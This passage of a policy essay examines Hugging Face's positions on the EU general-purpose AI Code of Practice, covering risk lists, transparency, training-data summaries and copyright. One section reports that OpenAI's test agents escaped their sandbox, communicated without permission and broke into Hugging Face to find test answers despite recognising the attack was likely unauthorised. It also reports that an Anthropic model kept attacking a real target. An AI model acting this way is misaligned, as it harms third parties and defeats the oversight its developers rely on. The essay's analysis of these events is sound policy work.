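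The third draft went the other way and moved discrimination to the optional list. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the Act gives discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, blamed the change on pressure from companies. They also cited a letter from the Act's lead negotiators, who argued that a risk can be systemic simply because so many people use a model. This is close to Hugging Face's argument about careless deployment.

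Kaffee and the rights groups agreed that the drafters neglected present harms, but the rights groups wanted more compulsory risks and Kaffee wanted fewer. In her March post, she did not object to the removal of discrimination from the compulsory list, although Hugging Face had treated it as one of the better-grounded entries three months earlier. She was mainly concerned in March about the burden on developers, which a compulsory discrimination test would have increased.

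### Would only 5 to 15 companies be affected?

Kaffee thought small developers had reason to worry about the systemic-risk rules, even though the drafters expected them to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. She saw small, focused teams reaching top performance, partly by building on open models and data. She also noticed that the "proportionate" requirements in the draft were mostly proportionate to the risk, not to the size of the developer.

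The chairs later conceded part of this. They repeated that they had written the chapter for 5 to 15 providers, but warned that the 10^25 threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. In July 2025, Prović put the number of models above the threshold at about 33, which is consistent with 5 to 15 providers because one company can have several such models. The chairs wanted the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier to contest. Kaffee wanted a shorter list of compulsory risks, which would help small providers even if the threshold stayed the same.

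The small team Kaffee describes may have few employees, but it isn't poor if it can pay to train a model with 10^25 FLOPs. If one advanced chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, that training takes roughly 7 million chip-hours. A cheaper model that performs as well as the leaders would support her case better. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors mention DeepSeek's R1, which its maker says fell below the threshold but which the AI Office could still designate as a systemic risk.

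In August 2025, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, released *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based mainly on the code that anyone can copy for free. The template saves a small company much of the drafting needed to comply, but the company must still pay for the tests.

### The dispute over forbidden uses

Open-source advocates did win a different argument. The Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules* explains that earlier drafts would have made providers adopt acceptable-use policies and forbid certain uses of their models. An open-source licence can't forbid uses, because the standard definition of open source rules out discrimination against any field of activity. Developers would therefore have had to choose between following the code and being open-source. The organisation added that the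 bans would have achieved little, since users of a downloaded model could ignore or remove them.

It raised the problem after the first draft and saw no improvement in the second, so it wrote to the chairs with like-minded groups. The third draft made acceptable-use policies optional and exempted open-source models from the duty to prohibit certain uses. The final code keeps a similar exception in its copyright chapter, which lets open-source providers warn users against infringement in the model's documentation instead of restricting the licence. This objection was easier to meet than Kaffee's because the drafters could fix a conflict with licences without removing any risks they cared about from the list.

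### What the final code kept

The final list is close to what Kaffee had opposed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess the same four risks as in the third draft and must also look for others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the wider set, which includes major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to fundamental rights.

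| Hugging Face's position | Final code |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence belongs on the compulsory list | Yes |
| CBRN, manipulation and loss of control should move to a secondary list | No, all three remain compulsory |
| Accidents and careless deployment deserve more weight | Partly, as risks that providers must look for |
| Independent researchers should lead the work on risks | Mostly no; providers assess their own models, with outside evaluation in some cases |
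| Duties should depend on the developer's size | Partly; smaller companies should have simpler ways to comply where proportionate |
| The code needs regular updates | The chairs recommended this, for instance every two years, but left it to the Commission |

The process had more than 1,000 participants, so nobody can say which changes were due to Hugging Face. But the table shows that the drafters were more willing to adjust how providers comply than to drop a severe risk.

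### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into some of the company's internal systems. The AI system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models on its site. It did not yet know whose model was responsible.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing how well they could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI also cited an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, complex cyber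 operations.

This strongly supports Kaffee's decision to keep cyber offence on the list. Hugging Face had warned in December 2024 about AI that searches for leaked secrets and exploits them, which is part of what happened, although it had imagined human hackers directing the AI.

Her comment about science fiction has held up much less well. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Its August report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes agents that passed information to each other without permission, divided up work and pursued goals they had picked up from one another. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on. The unauthorised messages began on 12 May, but OpenAI did not connect its models to the break-in until 20 July.

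OpenAI has an interest in how people understand the story, so outside evidence matters. Hugging Face's records, with more than 17,000 logged events, independently confirm the break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour and published a 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier weeks is largely the company's own. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last.

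Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. These cases are weaker evidence of loss of control. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open, so they mostly assumed that the real targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic regards the cases as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour. However, one older model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped.

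None of this was a permanent loss of control. OpenAI's agents were trying to get test answers rather than independence, and the company could still isolate the model. But people lost effective control of powerful agents for days, and a third party was harmed as a result. A developer now has the kind of specific scenario Kaffee asked for when she accepted cyber offence as a systemic risk.

The incidents don't settle her other two objections. Her biology source, from December 2024, described the models of that time, and opinions were shifting by the following spring. In May 2025, Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons. That was a company's judgement about its own product, the kind of evidence Kaffee distrusts, but it makes "no immediate risk" a poor basis for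 policy on later models. On manipulation, her own INTIMA study showed later in 2025 that three researchers could test whether chatbots encourage emotional attachment. Large-scale manipulation is harder to test, but the study suggests small teams can measure at least some of the behaviour involved.

### Implausible, or only hard to measure?

Kaffee's March post claimed that some risks, above all loss of control, were implausible, and that small developers had no sound way to measure them. The events of 2026 refute the first claim for loss of control, at least in its milder forms, but make the second more convincing. OpenAI has far more money and staff than any small laboratory, yet its own safety test caused the break-in. An internal team had seen some of the suspicious activity in late May, but no one understood what it meant.

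If even the largest companies struggle to run these tests safely, a small developer can hardly do it alone. That supports Hugging Face's proposal for shared research outside the companies, but it doesn't support moving the risk to an optional list, because the risk is just as large when the developer is too small to measure it. The code allows for a better solution, since its recitals encourage providers to share test methods and infrastructure.

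Hugging Face and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, made the public statements after the attack, not Kaffee. The company wrote that AI-driven attacks were "no longer theoretical". Delangue called for "radical transparency" from OpenAI and, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. Neither addressed whether loss of control should be on the EU's list. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable under the Act and note that OpenAI disclosed it to European regulators, but they warn that the reporting duty may not cover future incidents.

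Hugging Face also took the attack as an argument for open models. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, safety filters blocked their requests for containing real attack data. They instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This is good evidence that defenders need capable models they can run themselves. But OpenAI expects open-source models to soon have attack capabilities comparable to those of its own models, and developers can't recall a model's weights after publishing them.

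## What does Kaffee want AI developers to disclose?

Kaffee wanted the code of practice to require less on disputed risks and more on openness. According to the comments she posted for Hugging Face in March 2025, clear, enforceable commitments would do the most good in transparency and copyright. These problems already exist, and people understand them well enough to write workable rules. The rules would also cover far more models, including the many that large developers sell but don't regard as "frontier".

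Different groups need different facts about a model. Regulators need to know how much computation went into training, because the systemic-risk threshold depends on it. A company building a product needs to know whether its test questions were in the training data, which would inflate the model's score. Researchers who study bias need to know how the developer filtered the data. Authors and newspapers want to know whether a developer copied their work, and private individuals want to know whether it copied their personal data. *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), by the open-knowledge think tank Open Future, points out that individuals need the sources, collection dates and anonymisation methods together to find out.

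### What the third draft cut

Kaffee wrote that the third draft had "severely diminished" the transparency commitments. Developers would no longer have to tell companies building on a model what was in its training data. Only authorities would learn about energy use, the handling of personal or prohibited data, and certain evaluations. Kaffee objected that companies need this information to decide where they can safely use a model and what further tests to run.

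Her comparison with the previous version is only partly right, because the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already limited disclosure of energy use, personal-data measures and test results to authorities. Hugging Face had asked for wider disclosure after the first draft, but the drafters did not agree.

The third draft also made cuts that Kaffee's post does not mention. The second draft would have required developers to tell authorities what share of the data came from each type of source, such as web crawling or users, and to describe all tests and their results. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) introduced the new form to simplify compliance. The form left out the shares, and only providers of models with systemic risk would have to report evaluation results in it.

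### Why open models should have less paperwork

In the same post, Kaffee welcomed the decision to exempt open-source models without systemic risk from the form. Hugging Face had argued that some of the requirements were redundant for such models and added administrative work.

This fits with her call for more transparency if the goal is to inform the public rather than to produce paperwork. A developer who publishes its data, code and test results tells the public more than a regulator would learn from the form. But the exemption doesn't require publishing them, so a developer can qualify without disclosing its energy use or how it filtered out personal data. An exempt model can therefore be less transparent to regulators than a closed one. Kaffee's position would be more consistent if the exemption required public documentation of the data, though legislators would have to make that change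 because the Act sets the conditions.

Kaffee also objected that the third draft discouraged developers from sharing evaluations and related research data. The second draft had encouraged every company except small and medium-sized ones to share them. In her view, sharing this work openly improves safety research everywhere and matters most for risks that scientists still disagree about.

It is reasonable to share some material only with regulators and other laboratories. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, and detailed results from a weapons test could help an attacker. These risks don't justify discouraging sharing in general.

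### Who sees what under the final code

The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces the final transparency chapter, which contains three measures. Providers must document each model and keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. They must give the relevant parts to authorities and to companies building on the model. They must also keep the records accurate and secure.

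The *Model Documentation Form* sets out who is entitled to each item:

| Information | Authorities, on request | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Types and sources of training data | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes |
| Subjects, regions and languages covered | Yes | No |
| Measures against illegal content and unlawful use of personal data | Yes | No |
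| Measures against bias | Yes | No |
| Computation and energy used in training | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | Exact for the AI Office, a range for national authorities | A range |

Companies can request more information if they need it to understand the model's abilities and limits or to comply with the Act. The provider normally has 14 days to answer. This partly addresses Kaffee's objection, although a company has to know what to ask for. The public has no right to see any of this documentation, because the code only encourages providers to consider publishing it. The form also has no field for test results.

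### The training-data summary

The main public document is the training-data summary, which open-source providers must publish too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". It has three parts:

- **General information** covers the provider, the model, the types and languages of the data, and their approximate size.
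- **Data sources** covers public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data, meaning data that another AI model generated.
- **Data processing** covers how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

Providers must name the large public datasets they used. For websites they crawled themselves, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. They can say much less about private data, and for commercially licensed works they mainly have to say whether they have signed licensing agreements. This lack of detail matters little to a newspaper that sold its own archive, but when a developer buys data from an intermediary, the people who created the content may not know about the sale.

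Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation published a blueprint before the Commission settled on this version. Jernite contributed to the discussions behind it and explained it in Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*. Kaffee isn't named as an author of either document. Jernite supported listing web domains because a short list can reveal a lot. For example, FineWeb, a dataset of web pages, draws on 4 million domains, but the top 1,000 supply 13% of its pages and the top 10,000 supply 28%.

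Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) acknowledges that the official template adopted the blueprint's categories of data and covers every stage of training. But the AI Office replaced exact dataset sizes with broad ranges, and it replaced technical accounts of filtering and anonymisation with "general descriptions". A developer can now write that it used state-of-the-art filters without giving further details.

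The two documents also differ on how providers should list web domains. The blueprint asked for the top 5% or 100,000 domains, with separate lists for text, images and video. The official rule asks for the top 10%, which for a crawl the size of FineWeb would be 400,000 domains, at least twice as many as in the blueprint. This makes it stricter for a model trained only on text. But providers may be able to combine all three media into one list, in which the volume of text could hide the main sources of video.

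The AI Office had to balance these demands against trade secrets, which the Act requires it to take into account. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Developers compete on how they choose and combine data, so a detailed summary could help rivals copy their methods. Jernite accepted that trade secrets deserve "due consideration" but not "absolute deference".

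The objection is reasonable for the exact mix of data and the filtering code. It is weaker for a list of domains, which reveals where a developer looked for data but not what it kept or how often it used that data. Kaffee mentions another reason for silence, which is that developers who document their data openly may attract lawsuits that secretive competitors avoid. A rule that applies to everyone reduces this disadvantage.

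### SmolLM3 as an example

SmolLM3's summary shows how simple the task can be for a model trained on public data. Hugging Face links to eight large datasets of web pages, scientific articles, code, mathematics and chat examples. It answers "no" to the questions about licensed data, other private datasets, crawlers and user data. It also discloses that two Qwen3 models generated some of the training data.

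The summary is weakest on opt-outs. Hugging Face says that each dataset's custodian handled them in its own way, that the web data came from the Common Crawl archive, which follows websites' instructions to crawlers, and that it used the latest version of each dataset. But Hugging Face built some of these datasets itself, including FineWeb-Edu, so it is partly referring rightsholders back to itself. And because Hugging Face ran no crawler for the model, the summary lists no domains. A newspaper would have to search for its articles in the datasets, which are at least public.

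In the AI Accountability Lab's *SmolLM3-3B*, researchers at Trinity College Dublin gave the summary 82.5% for transparency and 86% for usefulness, a B+ on each. The summary got full marks for usefulness on public data sources and zero on synthetic data.

### How well have large providers complied?

Large providers were slow to publish summaries. In December 2025, four months after the duty began, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found no meaningful summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's latest models. More appeared around August 2026, when enforcement began. By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that seemed to need one but had none, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6.

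The published summaries vary widely in quality. The French company Pleias received A+ for both transparency and usefulness. Google's summaries got C+ for transparency and C for usefulness. OpenAI's got C+ and D+, as did Anthropic's summary for Claude Haiku 5.5. Most of Anthropic's other summaries and all of Meta's got C and D+.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains what was wrong with the summaries available in August. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which version they used, so nobody could check which pages it contained. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, though the template explicitly requires this. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them almost by accident.

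The graders are not entirely neutral. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the grading method. Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla, who is a co-author, also helped write the policy brief behind the blueprint and wrote the 2025 developer guide with Kaffee. The method also favours models like SmolLM3, because "no" is a complete answer to most questions about private data. But a missing list of domains is easy to verify without a grading scheme.

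OpenAI, however, told Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) that it publishes summaries in compliance with the Act. The AI Office will have to decide whether such summaries are detailed enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported that many of them concerned copyright.

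### Copyright policies and opt-outs

Every GPAI provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A 2019 EU directive lets people copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Rightsholders can opt out, except when the mining is for scientific research. The policy must explain how the provider finds and respects these opt-outs.

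The usual method for websites is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. Developers can follow it easily, but it applies to a site rather than a particular work, so a photographer can't use it to protect a picture that appears on somebody else's website.

Hugging Face supported common standards for opt-outs but had doubts about making each developer write its own policy. In its December 2024 comments, it warned that this would lead to a patchwork of rules, with small developers struggling with the legal costs and individual artists facing a different procedure at every company. Hugging Face wanted common guidance on what an acceptable policy looks like at each stage of development.

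In March, Kaffee added that open developers release models and datasets for uses they can't predict, in countries with different laws. She also noticed that explicit exemptions for small and medium-sized companies had disappeared. The second draft had exempted these companies from several tasks, such as handling complaints from rightsholders and documenting their checks on other people's datasets.

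The drafters could not remove the policy altogether, because the Act requires it. Kaffee's concern about costs applies most to a small team without a lawyer that assembles a dataset from many sources. It applies less to a team that reuses well-documented datasets, although that team still depends on the datasets' creators having respected opt-outs.

Rightsholders think the current system protects them too little. In March 2026, the European Parliament called for new rules to protect creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). The technology industry fears that the rules will become too strict. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, argues that forcing developers to follow ineffective opt-out methods would make AI development in Europe harder and more expensive, and prefers international standards. The Commission opened a consultation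 on copyright and AI in September, so the rules may still change.

The EU's Court of Justice may also change the legal position. In November 2026, one of its advisers gave *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He treats copying for AI training as reproduction, which normally requires permission, but finds that the text-and-data-mining exception would not unreasonably harm rightsholders. His opinion does not bind the judges, and he considers the training question hypothetical in this case. If the court eventually takes the same view, opting out will be rightsholders' main protection against AI training. They can only opt out effectively if they know which crawlers to block, and the Dublin researchers found that some companies still don't name theirs.

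### Reporting flaws after release

A summary written before release can't describe problems that users discover later. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose a way to report these problems, modelled on computer security. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw (often 90 days), and then publishes.

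AI models fit this system badly because people expect them to make mistakes. One junk email that gets past a spam filter is not worth reporting, but a repeatable way to get any message past it is. Bias is even harder to report because a single answer rarely proves it and the person reporting it may have chosen unusual examples. The authors therefore use "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Unlike a security vulnerability, a flaw need not be exploitable by an attacker.

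This definition requires the developer to state the intent and scope in a detailed model card, the document that accompanies a model. Suppose the card for an image generator promises that pictures of doctors will match the profession's actual share of women, and a user finds that nearly all of them show men. The process would work as follows:

1. The user submits the prompts and images and explains which promise they contradict.
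2. The developer checks that the examples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour violates the card.
3. If the developer rejects the report, for instance because the sample is biased, the user can appeal to an independent panel.
4. The panel can ask for the developer's own data and examine it confidentially.
5. Once someone accepts the report, software keeps the examples and retests later versions in case the flaw returns.

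The panel is the most valuable part of the proposal because the developer of a closed model is often the only one who can verify a problem, and it has an interest in denying it. But the developer also writes the model card, so it can avoid reports by promising very little. Kaffee and her coauthors mention that Mistral's card for an early base model was too sparse for their process. They propose a "common use" clause, which would bring a purpose the card leaves out into scope if enough people use a general-purpose model for it. They don't set the threshold, and nothing in the proposal forces a developer to take part.

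Flaws in open models are easier to prove because anyone can rerun a test on the same downloaded version, whereas a company can quietly change an online model so that outsiders can't reproduce the problem. But flaws in open models are also harder to fix, because a corrected version helps only those who download it, and the paper doesn't propose a way to reach everyone else.

The authors planned a trial at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, with model cards, statistical reports and an independent panel. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents another system for reporting AI flaws, cites their paper for the point that existing security procedures have few precedents for many machine-learning problems.
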